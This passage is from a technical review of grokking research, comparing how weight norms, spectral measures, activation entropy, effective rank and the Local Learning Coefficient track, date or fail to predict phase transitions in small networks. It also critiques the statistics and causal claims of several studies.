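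When the MNIST run was continued to 10 million steps, test accuracy fell to about 50% while training accuracy stayed perfect. The paper calls this late failure anti-grokking. Chance accuracy for ten digits would be 10%, although the abstract describes the drop as a fall to chance. The modular addition transformer also stopped generalising late in training. With weight decay of 0.01, the MNIST network lost very little accuracy.

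The table compares the measures on the MNIST network without weight decay, using results from this paper and an earlier version by Prakash and Martin (2025), *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*.

| Measure | What it measures | During the late collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | overall size of the weights | keeps rising |
| Activation sparsity | share of activations below a threshold | keeps rising |
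| Absolute weight entropy | sum of $-\lvert w\rvert\log\lvert w\rvert$ over the weights | falls sharply |
| Local circuit complexity | change in predictions after setting 10% of weights to zero | stays low |
| Spectral exponent | how quickly the largest eigenvalues of a weight matrix thin out | falls from 2.9 to 1.1 |
| Correlation traps | unusually large eigenvalues after shuffling a weight matrix | appear for the first time |

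The weight norm rises both while the network learns to generalise and while it loses that ability, so a rising norm does not distinguish the two phases. Activation sparsity has the same problem, because its curve bends slightly near peak test accuracy even in the run with weight decay, where no large collapse follows.

Golechha proposed a sharp fall in absolute weight entropy as a sign of generalisation. The measure is misleading because, despite its name, it depends on the scale of the weights. If a weight grows from 0.5 to 2, its contribution falls from 0.35 to −1.39. Weight growth alone can therefore lower the measure, and part of the fall may come from the same growth that raises the weight norm.

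The spectral exponent, $\alpha$, describes the upper tail of the distribution of a weight matrix's squared singular values. If the density near size $x$ falls as $x^{-\alpha}$, a smaller exponent means that very large values are more common. It differs from αReQ, which describes the decay of an ordered activation spectrum. In the MNIST network without weight decay, the average exponent fell from 4.0 at 100,000 steps, before generalisation, to 2.9 at 1 million steps, near peak test accuracy, and to 1.1 at 10 million steps, after the collapse.

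The exponent also moves in the same direction throughout, so it needs a fixed threshold to separate the last two phases. In the underlying theory, the ideal value is 2 and lower values indicate overfitting. The measured average of 2.9 at peak accuracy is not close to that ideal, though the later value of 1.1 is clearly below it. In the modular addition transformer, the exponent instead rose at the collapse, to 3.1 in one example. The earlier version of the paper places the drop below 2 before and during the fall in MNIST test accuracy, while the later version places it just after the fall. The exponent may therefore describe the collapse without giving much warning of it.

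Prakash and Martin consider correlation traps the stronger signal. They find traps by shuffling the entries of a weight matrix and comparing its eigenvalues with those expected from a random matrix. Shuffling leaves the weight norm unchanged, so traps reflect properties that the norm does not measure, such as a few extreme weights or a shift in their average. There were no traps at 100,000 or a million steps. At 10 million, the first layer had 7.5 on average and the second had one. The network with weight decay also had traps, two in the first layer and one in the second, but its accuracy fell only slightly, so the presence of traps does not show how severe the failure will be.

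Both preferred measures are computed from the weights, so the comparison is evidence against using the norm alone, but not evidence for using activations instead of weights. Sparsity, the only measure computed directly from activations, did not detect the collapse either. Martin also created WeightWatcher, the software that calculates the exponent and the traps, and co-developed the theory that supplies their thresholds, so replication by another group would make the result more convincing.

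Kumar and colleagues (2024) explain grokking as a transition from lazy to rich training. This explanation is compatible with both falling and rising norms. In lazy training, the network fits the data with small relative changes to its weights and roughly keeps its initial features. In rich training, it learns new features. A network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, and output $ab$ shows why large initial weights encourage lazy training. To raise the output by 1, each weight must grow by 41% if $a=b=1$, but by only 0.5% if $a=b=10$.

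On this account, a large weight norm can delay grokking because the network can fit its training data without changing its features much. Weight decay can shorten the delay, but the features may eventually change without it. Measuring the features is therefore a more direct way to detect the transition, although some measures of features share the problems of weight norms.

### When the norm of features marks a transition

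*Neural Collapse Dynamics* (Rupa, 2026) studies the feature norm, the average length of the activation vectors in a classifier's last hidden layer. The transition is neural collapse, a late stage of training in which the activations for each class gather around a single point and the class centres spread out evenly. For most networks, Rupa dates its onset to the first epoch at which within-class variance is less than 1% of between-class variance.

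In an MLP trained on MNIST, the feature norm fell from about 27 early in training to about 1.05 at the onset of collapse. For each combination of architecture and dataset, the norm at onset varied by less than 8%. Weight decay changed the timing of the collapse but had little effect on this value. The value differed between architectures, and for the image classifier ResNet-20 on MNIST it was 5.87, more than five times the value for the MLP.

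The loss function provides part of the explanation for this regularity. Rupa trained on cross-entropy for 200 epochs and then switched to squared error, which asks for outputs of a fixed size. When the MLP stayed on cross-entropy for 600 epochs, its feature norm remained between 11 and 25 and it did not collapse. For $K$ classes and very small weight decay, Rupa's simplified model gives a feature norm at collapse of

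$$\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{K}},$$

which is 0.95 for ten digits, close to the measured value for the MLP. In the same model, multiplying all the target outputs by 4 would double the feature norm without changing how the classes are arranged. A feature-norm threshold can therefore depend on the units of the labels, just as a weight-norm threshold can depend on how a network divides scale between its layers.

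Rupa also tested whether the feature norm causes collapse by multiplying the last hidden layer's weights by 0.3 or 3 at the switch in loss. The feature norm returned to about the same value at onset in every case. Onset came at epoch 317 on average after either change, compared with 287 without one, a difference within the variation between seeds. Rupa therefore treats the threshold as a marker of the collapsed state and does not recommend it as a warning. In 12 runs, the feature norm crossed its threshold an average of 75 epochs before onset, but the thresholds came from completed runs. In Rupa's comparison of feature norm, training loss, training error, weight norm and gradient norm, none gave useful advance warning.

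A small vision transformer had an even more consistent feature norm, 12.67 with 1% variation between seeds, but its final LayerNorm keeps the norm close to $\sqrt{128}$, or 11.3, whatever the network has learned. Before that layer, the norm averaged 907 and varied by 15.5%.

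## Experiments that intervene on norm, rank or optimiser

Researchers can change a measure directly, or change the optimiser while the network's behaviour stays the same, to test whether the measure helps to cause a phase change, reflects it or only responds to the optimiser. Two studies of modular addition do this. The first disturbs a transformer's activations to stop their variance from concentrating in a few directions. The second switches optimisers partway through training and limits the rank of weight matrices.

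### The fall in activation entropy

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* studies a one-layer transformer as it learns addition modulo 97 from 20% of the pairs. The researchers used AdamW with $\eta=0.001$, $\lambda=1$ and batches of 512. Every 200 steps, they recorded the network's activations just before the output layer on the same 512 training examples. They computed the spectral entropy of these activations and divided it by its maximum, $\ln 128$, to get a value between 0 and 1.

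Over ten seeds, this entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start (an effective rank of about 44) to an average of 0.609 at grokking onset (an effective rank of about 19). Onset, defined as 99% test accuracy, came at step 14,360 on average. The weight norm rose while the network memorised its examples and then levelled off. The choice of probe inputs made little difference, and in a repeat of the experiment, curves from training and held-out examples never differed by more than 0.015.

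The entropy value that the paper calls a critical threshold, 0.609, is the average at onset, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Because entropy falls steadily, a run that grokked at 0.654 had not yet reached the threshold. In a separate set of five runs, three grokked while their entropy was still above it. The paper nonetheless reports that entropy fell below the threshold 1,020 steps before onset on average.

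The paper's main results section derives the lead of 1,020 steps differently. There, the alarm is the first fall of more than 0.05 within five evaluations (1,000 steps), about four times the average rate of decline. This alarm preceded onset in all ten runs, but in only five of ten on a second task, composing permutations of five objects, where networks grokked much sooner. Because onset is set at 99%, test accuracy may already have been rising during part of the lead.

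To check what the remaining directions represented, the researchers also measured how closely each of the ten directions with the most variance followed a single Fourier wave in the answer $a+b$. In five runs, the average correlation rose from about 0.25 after memorisation to 0.62 at onset. This suggests the activations were concentrating on the waves that the general algorithm needs. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.82 between this alignment and entropy, but that is weaker evidence because any two quantities that drift steadily through training will be strongly correlated.

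### Entropy and weight norm as predictors

To compare entropy with other measures, the researchers used 1,436 checkpoints from before onset to fit a separate power law for each measure, predicting the time left until onset. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of variance that the fit explains, and a negative value means the fit did worse than always guessing the average.

| Predictor | $R^2$ | Size of correlation with time left |
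|---|---|---|
| Distance of entropy from 0.609 | 0.507 | 0.735 |
| Entropy | 0.379 | 0.733 |
| Weight norm | 0.074 | 0.433 |
| Inverse of weight norm | 0.074 | 0.452 |
| Share of training examples answered wrongly | −0.074 | 0.162 |
| Speed of change in entropy | −0.119 | 0.041 |
| Speed of change in weight norm | −0.164 | 0.112 |

According to the paper, the entropy gap (first row) beats every alternative by a factor of at least 6.8, but that is its advantage over the weight norm, and its advantage over plain entropy is only 1.3. The gap also benefits from a threshold estimated from onset values, which the norm lacks. Subtracting this threshold, 0.609, hardly changes the correlation with the time left, so most of the gain in $R^2$ comes from fitting the power law better. Without a threshold, $R^2$ is 0.379 for entropy and 0.074 for the weight norm.

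The power law also seems to fit the norm poorly. If the correlations in the table are ordinary Pearson correlations, a straight line would explain 19% of the variance using the norm and 54% using entropy. Entropy would still be the better predictor in this network, but it would explain only about three times as much variance.

Entropy falls steadily during training, so some of its advantage may come from tracking how long training has run. The comparison does not include the step number as a predictor. Based on the onset times listed for the separate set of five runs, the step number alone would explain about 12% of the variance in time left, more than the norm did in the main experiment.

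The researchers fitted the power law to nine runs and tested it on the tenth. Forecasts made at the last step before grokking missed the onset by 3.2% on average, or about 460 steps. This is less precise than it appears, because evaluations were 200 steps apart and predicting immediate onset would have been more accurate. For forecasts made throughout training, the paper gives a 95% range of about 6,000 steps either way.

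The paper also argues that norm and entropy carry independent information because their correlation is only −0.248. However, its reported 95% confidence interval, −0.049 to 0.050, excludes that estimate. This is the range expected for 1,556 points if norm and entropy were uncorrelated. An interval around the estimate would run from about −0.29 to −0.20, and it should be wider because neighbouring checkpoints from the same run are similar. A weak correlation also does not rule out a causal link. The norm levels off early while entropy keeps falling, so a straight line would describe their relationship poorly even if one affected the other.

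### Trying to stop the fall in entropy

The researchers then tried to hold entropy up by mixing activations. At each step, they replaced 10% of each example's activation vector $z_i$ with that of the next example in the batch:

$$\tilde z_i=0.9\,z_i+0.1\,z_{i+1}.$$

The network trained on the average of its ordinary loss and the loss from these mixed activations. All ten runs still grokked, but the average onset moved from step 14,360 to 19,420. The paper reports this delay as 5,020 steps, although its averages differ by 5,060. The p-value was 0.044 in a one-sided test and would be about 0.09 in a two-sided one.

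In another 30 runs, the researchers kept the mixing and also rescaled the weights at each step to match the baseline's norm. Of these, 28 grokked, on average 8,304 steps later than the baseline ($p=5\times10^{-5}$). The researchers concluded that the fall in entropy, not the weight norm, is the main cause of the delay. They also acknowledged that mixing may have had side effects on gradients and Adam's running averages.

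The main difficulty is that mixing does not change entropy directly. If neighbouring examples in a batch are independent, mixing multiplies the activation covariance by $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$ on average, which shrinks all the eigenvalues by the same factor and leaves the entropy unchanged. The slower fall in entropy must therefore have come from the network's response to training on mixed activations. This training could have delayed grokking for other reasons, with entropy falling later only because the network generalised later.

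The mixing runs are also hard to reconcile with a critical threshold. According to the paper, mixing kept entropy from falling below 0.609, yet every run grokked. Either a network can grok without crossing the threshold, or entropy did eventually cross it and mixing only slowed its fall.

Matching the norm by rescaling the weights creates another problem, because it also affects later updates. AdamW's updates have almost the same length whatever the size of the weights, so shrinking the weights by 10% makes the next update about 11% larger relative to them. In a network without normalisation, rescaling also changes the size of the output scores, which affects the gradients.

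Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated the effect of the weight norm from that of the size of the output scores. In a two-layer MLP trained on cross-entropy, holding the norm 15% higher made grokking take 3.4 times as long. Truong then kept the higher norm but divided the output scores by a constant before computing the loss, which returned them to their original size. This removed 83% of the extra delay with modulus 59 and 89% with modulus 97. Two networks with the same norm can therefore differ in the size of their output scores, which strongly affects when they grok, and mixing could well have changed that size.

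The experiment had no runs with rescaling but no mixing, which would have shown how much delay the rescaling caused. The runs with both took about 3,200 steps longer than those with mixing alone. Unless this difference was due to chance, the norm or the rescaling did affect the timing. In another of Truong's experiments, freezing the norm after memorisation, instead of letting it fall, lengthened the remaining time to grok from 4,225 to 7,200 steps with modulus 59 and from 1,950 to 6,600 steps with modulus 97. Making the norm follow a baseline is a milder change than freezing it, but these results suggest that it could also delay grokking.

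Other work from the same group also suggests that the norm matters. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of six transformer runs grokked when the researchers froze the norm or removed weight decay after memorisation, while all three baseline runs did. The mixing experiment is therefore evidence that disturbing the activations delays grokking, but it does not rule out a role for the norm.

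Entropy can also fall without generalisation. When the researchers trained an MLP on addition modulo 41, it memorised its examples and its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. An entropy threshold of 0.609 would have given a false alarm. The alignment with Fourier waves never exceeded 0.052, so the activations became concentrated without acquiring the structure the transformer learned.

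The paper attributes this to architecture, suggesting that attention helps networks learn Fourier features. However, MLPs do grok modular addition in other experiments, including those of Truong and colleagues, so a researcher cannot tell from the architecture alone whether low entropy will lead to generalisation.

*Meltdown* (2026) reports a more specific test of entropy in a trained network that generates 3D shapes. One targeted change to the activations corrected a failed output in all 100 seeds and lowered spectral entropy only slightly, from 1.639 to 1.613. Keeping only the 20 strongest directions lowered entropy further, to 1.582, but did not correct the output in any seed. Entropy indicated how close the network was to failure, but lowering it was not enough to prevent the failure. The grokking study does not compare different ways of lowering entropy.

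### Changing the optimiser after grokking

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, studied the effective rank of weight matrices, calculated from their unsquared singular values. Their first network was an MLP with 128 hidden units that learned addition modulo 97. They trained it on squared error with a constant learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.01. They used full-batch gradients, so batch noise could not affect the results.

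All 15 seeds reached 95% test accuracy, the threshold used here for grokking onset, at around step 12,600. The effective rank of the first layer was still about 116 then. It began to fall clearly about 6,400 steps later and reached 104 by step 100,000. 99% of the total fall came after onset. The weight norms kept growing throughout this period, although test accuracy had reached 100% by step 15,000.

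The late changes come from a small constant in AdamW. The rescaled gradient is

$$u=\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon},$$

where $m$ is a running average of the gradient, $v$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. Early in training, $\epsilon$ is negligible. Once the network fits its data well, the gradients become so small that $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator. By step 50,000, $\sqrt v$ was smaller than $\epsilon$ for 99.8% of the weights.

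The update is then close to $m/\epsilon$, so AdamW behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of $\eta/\epsilon=100{,}000$. In this MLP, the remaining gradient mainly increased the largest singular values of the first layer. The top one almost doubled between steps 20,000 and 100,000, while the smaller half of the singular values barely changed. This raised the norm and made the spectrum more uneven, which lowered the effective rank.

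Mehendale and Chopra tested this explanation by continuing three of the runs from step 20,000 to step 100,000 with different optimisers. They adjusted weight decay so that it always shrank the weights by the same fraction per step.

| Optimiser after step 20,000 | Effective learning rate | First-layer norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 726 | 115.1 |
| AdamW, $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ | 1,000 | 658 | 117.8 |
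| Gradient descent | 1,000 | 662 | 117.8 |
| AdamW, $\epsilon=10^{-7}$ | 10,000 | 775 | 114.8 |
| Gradient descent | 10,000 | 783 | 114.6 |
| AdamW, $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ | 100,000 | 1,040 | 104.8 |
| Gradient descent | 100,000 | 833 | 108.3 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 100,000 | 1,093 | 103.8 |
| AdamW, $\epsilon=10^{-9}$ | at most 1,000,000 | 1,582 | 94.7 |

Test accuracy stayed at 100% in every run. Changing only $\epsilon$ moved the norm from 658 to 1,582 and the effective rank from 117.8 to 94.7. At the two lower effective learning rates, AdamW and gradient descent gave almost the same results. At the highest, 100,000, gradient descent needed momentum to match AdamW, so the effective learning rate explains most, but not all, of the pattern.

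Another continuation used gradient descent with a learning rate of only 0.001, so weight decay caused almost all of the change in the weights. The norm fell from 726 to 326, close to the value expected from decay alone, while the effective rank stayed at 115.1. Effective rank was therefore unaffected by uniform shrinkage, as it should be, but it still changed when the optimiser made some directions grow faster than others.

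A summary of the first layer's activations would probably have had the same problem. That layer's inputs are evenly distributed over all pairs of numbers, so the spectrum of its activations before the nonlinearity follows the spectrum of its weights, apart from the effect of centring. Measuring activations instead of weights avoids optimiser effects only when those effects do not change the activations.

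Weight decay also changed the size of the late fall in effective rank, but had little effect on when grokking began. When Mehendale and Chopra raised weight decay from 0 to 0.1, onset moved only from step 12,700 to step 13,400, while the fall in effective rank after onset shrank from 14.9% to 0.5%.

$\epsilon$ also matters outside modular arithmetic. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) tested four values in small language models trained for 2,000 steps. At the best learning rate, values from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-6}$ gave similar losses. At $10^{-4}$, training became more like SGD and the loss was clearly worse, especially in the wider model. Researchers who compare norms or weight spectra across runs should therefore check $\epsilon$ as well as the learning rate and weight decay.

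### Two falls in effective rank

The second network in Mehendale and Chopra's study was a one-layer transformer without normalisation, trained with $\lambda=1$. All 30 seeds memorised their training data within 250 steps, and 29 grokked, with onsets between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The remaining seed and six runs with weaker weight decay served as negative controls, and none of them grokked within 25,000 steps.

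The effective rank of $W_{\text{in}}$, the matrix that feeds the transformer's MLP block, fell twice. The first, early fall did not depend on grokking. By step 4,000, weight decay had shrunk the original random weights to only 2% of their initial size. Random weights are spread over every direction, so as they fade, the few directions that training maintains make up more of the spectrum and the effective rank falls.

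For example, suppose a matrix has 10 singular values of 3, which training maintains, and 90 singular values of 1 left over from initialisation. Its effective rank is 91. If the 90 smaller values shrink to 0.02, the effective rank falls to 14, although the network has learned nothing new. The transformer in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* was trained with the same learning rate and weight decay, so some of its early fall in activation entropy may have had the same cause.

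The second fall in effective rank closely followed the onset of grokking. Mehendale and Chopra dated it by the steepest fall after step 4,000, which came an average of 905 steps after onset. Across the 29 seeds, its timing correlated with onset at 0.99. They defined the measure on the first 15 seeds and then trained 15 more, in which the average lag was 850 steps. Effective rank therefore reliably dated the transition in this network.

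However, it gave little early warning. The second fall began on average about 1,900 steps before onset, but test accuracy had already reached 34% by then. In 28 of the 29 seeds, accuracy passed 10% before or at the start of the fall.

From step 4,000 to the end of training, the effective rank fell by 60% in the runs that grokked and by 15–23% in the negative controls. Only one control had the same weight decay as the main runs. In the controls with $\lambda=0.1$, about two thirds of the original random weights remained at step 4,000, so part of the later fall also comes from the decay of those weights.

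Comparing runs with the same weight decay at the same step avoids this problem. At step 12,500, Mehendale and Chopra counted how many directions of $W_{\text{in}}$ held 99% of the sum of its squared singular values. The count averaged 72 for the nine seeds that had not yet grokked and 32 for the 20 that had. It was 86 for the seed that never grokked. This ties the loss of rank to the transition itself, although only one control never grokked.

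For each matrix, they also found the smallest number of singular directions that left the network's outputs within 10% of their original values when only the strongest directions were kept. The four main matrices needed between 27 and 53 directions three thousand steps before onset, but only between 9 and 14 three thousand steps after it. They call this drop "subspace crystallisation".

For $W_{\text{in}}$, the count was halfway through its fall about 860 steps before onset, well before the steepest fall in effective rank. Weight decay may explain the lag. The network can stop relying on a direction before that direction disappears from the weight spectrum, because weight decay at this setting takes about 1,000 steps to shrink an unused direction to 37% of its size.

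Counting the directions needed to preserve accuracy, rather than outputs, can be misleading. In the MLP, the number needed to keep 99% of test accuracy fell from 110 just after onset to 65 at step 20,000, but the number needed to preserve the outputs stayed at about 122. The margin between the right answer and the best wrong one had grown more than fourfold, so the researchers could delete more directions before any prediction changed.

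Comparing MLPs trained from different seeds revealed a weakness in CKA. After Mehendale and Chopra rotated one network's activations to match another's, the second network's output layer produced the right answer from them 95.8% of the time. Yet the CKA between such networks averaged 0.096, lower than the 0.142 between untrained ones. Rotation cannot explain the low score, because CKA ignores it. The shared structure was enough to produce the right answer but probably accounted for only a small part of the variance that CKA weights most heavily.

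### Limiting the rank of the weights

Mehendale and Chopra tested whether low rank causes grokking by limiting the rank of a weight matrix from the start of training. They wrote the matrix as a product, $W=AB$, where the inner dimension $r$ sets the highest rank that $W$ can have. Training two matrices instead of one also changes the updates and the effect of weight decay, so they compared each limit with a control that used the same product at full rank. The table gives the transformer results for $W_{\text{in}}$ and for the embedding $W_E$, with five seeds per setting.

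| Rank limit | $W_{\text{in}}$: runs that grokked | $W_{\text{in}}$: mean onset | $W_E$: runs that grokked | $W_E$: mean onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-rank product | 5 | 14,100 | 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 | 14,350 | 1 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 | 16,312 | 4 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 | 16,417 | 0 | – |
| 8 | 1 | 12,500 | 0 | – |

The ordinary transformer's final solution needed only about 13 directions of $W_{\text{in}}$ and eight of $W_E$, so most of these rank limits were high enough to allow it. Lowering the rank still did not reliably make grokking start earlier. The average onsets are uncertain because they come from a few seeds whose onsets varied by thousands of steps, and they exclude runs that had not grokked by step 25,000. The falling number of runs that grokked is clearer evidence that limiting rank made grokking harder.

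The MLP results show why the full-rank control matters. Writing the first layer as a product, with no limit on rank, moved the onset of grokking from step 12,483 to step 1,667. Limiting the rank to 32 then delayed it to step 4,133. The rank limit therefore made grokking take about 2.5 times as long, although a comparison with the ordinary MLP would suggest that it made grokking three times as fast.

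Another test added a penalty on the sum of the first layer's singular values. The penalty reduced the effective rank before onset to 78.5, compared with 115.9 without it, and delayed grokking by about 3,500 steps. Neither method of lowering rank reliably sped up grokking, so the close timing in the transformer is better explained by rank falling as part of the transition than by low rank triggering it.

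These experiments do not completely rule out a causal role for the fall in rank. A network may need spare directions while it searches for a solution, even if it later discards them, so limiting rank from the start could do harm that a fall during the transition would not. To test whether the fall is necessary, an experiment would have to prevent it without disrupting the rest of training. These experiments also limit the rank of weights, so they do not directly test the claim about activation entropy.

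### Alarms in runs that never grok

Mehendale and Chopra also tested whether measures could warn of grokking without using test labels. Each measure triggered an alarm when it rose more than three standard deviations above its average over an initial window of training.

One measure used knowledge of the task. It took the Fourier transform of each hidden unit's weights, scaled it to length 1 and summed the fourth powers of its entries. The result is 0.5 for a single wave and about 0.02–0.03 for unstructured weights. In the MLP, the measure's alarm went off almost as soon as the initial window ended, whether the window lasted 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 steps, so the lead time depended mainly on the choice of window. The alarm also went off in all five networks trained on random labels and in all seven transformer controls, so even a measure designed around the correct algorithm did not predict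 which runs would grok.

The gradient norm did better in one setting. In the MLP it peaked just after onset, and the alarm depended strongly on the window.

| Initial window | Early alarms in 15 runs that grokked | False alarms in 5 random-label runs | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 steps | 15 | 5 | 9,000 steps |
| 5,000 steps | 15 | 0 | 2,500 steps |
| 10,000 steps | 3 | 3 | 0 steps |

Only one of the 63 combinations of measure, window and threshold gave early warning in every MLP run without a false alarm, and it used the 5,000-step window. Mehendale and Chopra therefore treat the result as exploratory. The conditions were also unusually favourable, with full-batch gradients and a constant learning rate. The random-label networks were imperfect controls because they reached only 84% training accuracy by the end, and a network that is still fitting its data may have a different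 gradient norm from one that has memorised it.

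## How well different measures locate a transition

To compare measures fairly, researchers need to log them on the same runs and use the same rule to date the transitions in each curve. If they choose a threshold for each measure by hand, they can easily favour one of them. A hidden Markov model avoids this by dividing a curve into stages without hand-picked thresholds.

### Hidden Markov models of training

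A hidden Markov model (HMM) assumes that a training run passes through a small number of states that nobody observes directly. From one checkpoint to the next, the run stays in its current state $j$ or moves to another state $k$ with a fixed probability $A_{jk}$. In a Gaussian HMM, the logged metrics $z_t$ vary around a mean $\mu_k$ with covariance $\Sigma_k$ while the run is in state $k$:

$$p(s_t=k\mid s_{t-1}=j)=A_{jk},\qquad z_t\mid (s_t=k)\sim\mathcal N(\mu_k,\Sigma_k).$$

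In 2023, Hu and colleagues fitted this model to their 14 weight statistics in four steps:

1. Compute the statistics at every checkpoint and rescale each one, run by run, to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Otherwise a norm in the hundreds would swamp a variance of 0.01.
2. Fit the model with the Baum–Welch algorithm. It starts from a guess, estimates how likely each checkpoint is to belong to each state, recalculates the means, covariances and transition probabilities from those estimates, and repeats until the fit stops improving.
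3. Try different numbers of states. Keep the number with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, on a fifth of the runs held back for this purpose.
4. Give each checkpoint its most likely state. A change of state is then a candidate transition.

The fit uses completed runs, so it can date transitions only after training ends. It can also produce boundaries where nothing abrupt happens. If a weight norm hovers around 60 and then drops to 45 within a few checkpoints, the boundary between two states marks the drop, but the HMM also divides a steady decline from 60 to 45 into levels. In Hu and colleagues' results, 40 runs of an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes of photographs, learned smoothly while the norms rose throughout, but the HMM still divided every run into the same series of states.

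Hu and colleagues trained the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues on modular addition from 40 seeds. The networks memorised their examples in the initial state and reached low loss in a later one, where the average weight norm was 1.68 standard deviations lower. The fastest runs went directly from the initial state to this low-loss state. Slower runs first stopped at a state where the norm had fallen by only 0.59 standard deviations, or overshot to one where it had fallen by 2.08 standard deviations. Hu and colleagues therefore associate fast generalisation with a "just-right" drop in the norm.

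This result suggested that the norm was important, but the comparison included only weight statistics, so it could not show whether gradients or activations would have done better. The pattern also depended on the training set-up. With layer normalisation and smaller batches, the transformer generalised about 30 times faster and all runs followed the same path.

In the original set-up, the share of checkpoints a run spent in each state explained 97.7% of the variance in when it reached 90% validation accuracy. Hu and colleagues point out that the shares are calculated from the whole run, so this is not a forecast. A run that generalises late will usually spend longer in the earlier states, which by itself produces part of the close fit.

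### Fifty-three measures on the same tasks

*Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* (ICML 2026) uses Gaussian HMMs to compare 53 measures on modular addition and a new multilingual variant. In the variant, the share of data for each language controls how much successive transitions overlap.

When transitions overlapped, the HMMs recovered the training phases less well from all 53 measures. Recovery also fell when the researchers fitted the HMM directly to validation accuracy, which suggests that the method is part of the problem. Suppose a network learns one language between steps 10,000 and 12,000 and another between steps 11,000 and 13,000. Its average accuracy never levels off between the two transitions, so an HMM that represents training as a series of levels has no middle level to fit. Poor recovery here does not necessarily mean that a measure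 failed to respond to the transitions.

Prediction entropy, PCA effective dimension and the Local Learning Coefficient were most consistently among the best measures at locating transitions. None of them is a weight or gradient norm, but this does not show that norms failed, because a norm could do well in some settings without consistently ranking near the top.

Prediction entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the possible answers. It needs no labels, but it depends on the size of the output scores, and therefore on the weight norm in networks without normalisation. With two classes, raising the margin between the scores from 5 to 10 lowers the entropy from 0.040 to 0.0005 without changing the answer. PCA effective dimension, like the participation ratio, measures how many principal directions account for much of the variance.

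### The Local Learning Coefficient

The Local Learning Coefficient (LLC) measures how quickly the region of good weights shrinks as the tolerance for error gets smaller. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from a local minimum $w^*$ of the loss $L$. They take $V(\epsilon)$ to be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is less than $\epsilon$ above $L(w^*)$. In the simplest case, for small $\epsilon$,

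$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

where the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC and $c$ is a constant. The general formula also includes a power of $-\log\epsilon$. Here $\lambda$ no longer stands for weight decay.

For the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the weights with loss below a tolerance $\epsilon$ form a disc with area proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. For $w_1^2w_2^4$, $\lambda=1/4$. Halving $\epsilon$ halves the first area but shrinks the second by only 16%. A lower LLC therefore means there are more ways to change the weights without raising the loss much, which Lau and colleagues interpret as a simpler solution.

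The LLC avoids the rescaling problem because it uses the exponent and ignores the constant $c$. In the earlier example, a hidden unit's output depends only on the product $ab$. If the loss is $(ab-6)^2$, the good weights around both $(2,3)$ and $(1,6)$ form a thin strip along the curve $ab=6$, with a width proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$. The LLC is therefore 1/2 at both points, although the squared norms are 13 and 37. The strip is about 1.7 times wider at $(2,3)$, which changes $c$ but not the exponent.

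Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, invertible change of variables leaves the local learning coefficient (LLC) unchanged. Rescaling weights while preserving the network's function is one such change, so weight decay cannot alter the true LLC just by shifting scale from one layer to another.

In practice, researchers have to estimate the LLC by sampling weights near $w^*$ and measuring how much the loss rises:

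$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{\ln n}\Big(\mathbb E\big[L_n(w)\big]-L_n(w^*)\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $L_n$ is the training loss. The sampler takes noisy gradient steps while a penalty pulls the weights back towards $w^*$. With 10,000 examples and an average rise in loss of 0.05, the estimate is about 54.

The estimate can still depend on scale, because the noise and the penalty both use ordinary distances between weights. For scale-invariant weights, where only direction matters, a perpendicular step of length 1 turns a weight vector of norm 10 by about 6 degrees, but one of norm 1 by 45 degrees. A falling norm could therefore change the estimate if the sampler's settings stay the same. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the sampled region should be large enough to capture the minimum but small enough to exclude neighbouring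 ones.

The definition assumes a local minimum, and a network in the middle of a phase change may not be at one. If sampling leads to weights with a lower loss than $w^*$, the estimate can be negative. Each sample also takes about as much computation as a training step, so taking 1,000 samples for every 100 steps of training would require roughly ten times as much computation as the training itself.

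Optimiser settings also affect the LLC. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on a dataset of small photographs, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the LLC and raised test accuracy. In these runs the optimiser led the network to a different solution, so the drop in the LLC was not due only to a change of scale. A researcher comparing runs would still need to keep these settings fixed or account for them.

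The LLC may also fail to separate transitions that happen close together. The forum post *developmental stages in multi problem grokking* describes networks that learned addition and multiplication at the same time. When one operation dominated the data, the LLC fell earlier, consistent with faster grokking on that operation. But the LLC curve showed no separate stages for the two operations.

### Effective rank at onset and after convergence

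Effective rank often falls during grokking, but its value at onset can be far from its final value. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) audited the practice of taking measurements at onset. Truong is also an author of the activation-entropy study described earlier, so the two studies are not independent.

In the main experiment, Truong trained two-layer MLPs on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps. Truong defined onset as the point where test accuracy reached 90%, and held the total weight norm at a fixed multiple of its usual value at that point. In networks that generalised fully, the effective rank of the embedding matrix, computed from squared singular values, was 3 to 5 times higher at onset than at the end of training. In the networks that grokked fastest on addition, the effective rank fell from about 50 to about 7.

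Measuring the rank at onset can also miss differences between runs. On addition, with the norm held at its usual onset value, the rank was 46 at onset and 42 at the end. With a norm 5% higher, the rank fell from 48 at onset to 12 at the end. The first network's embedding never compressed, and its accuracy levelled off near 99%.

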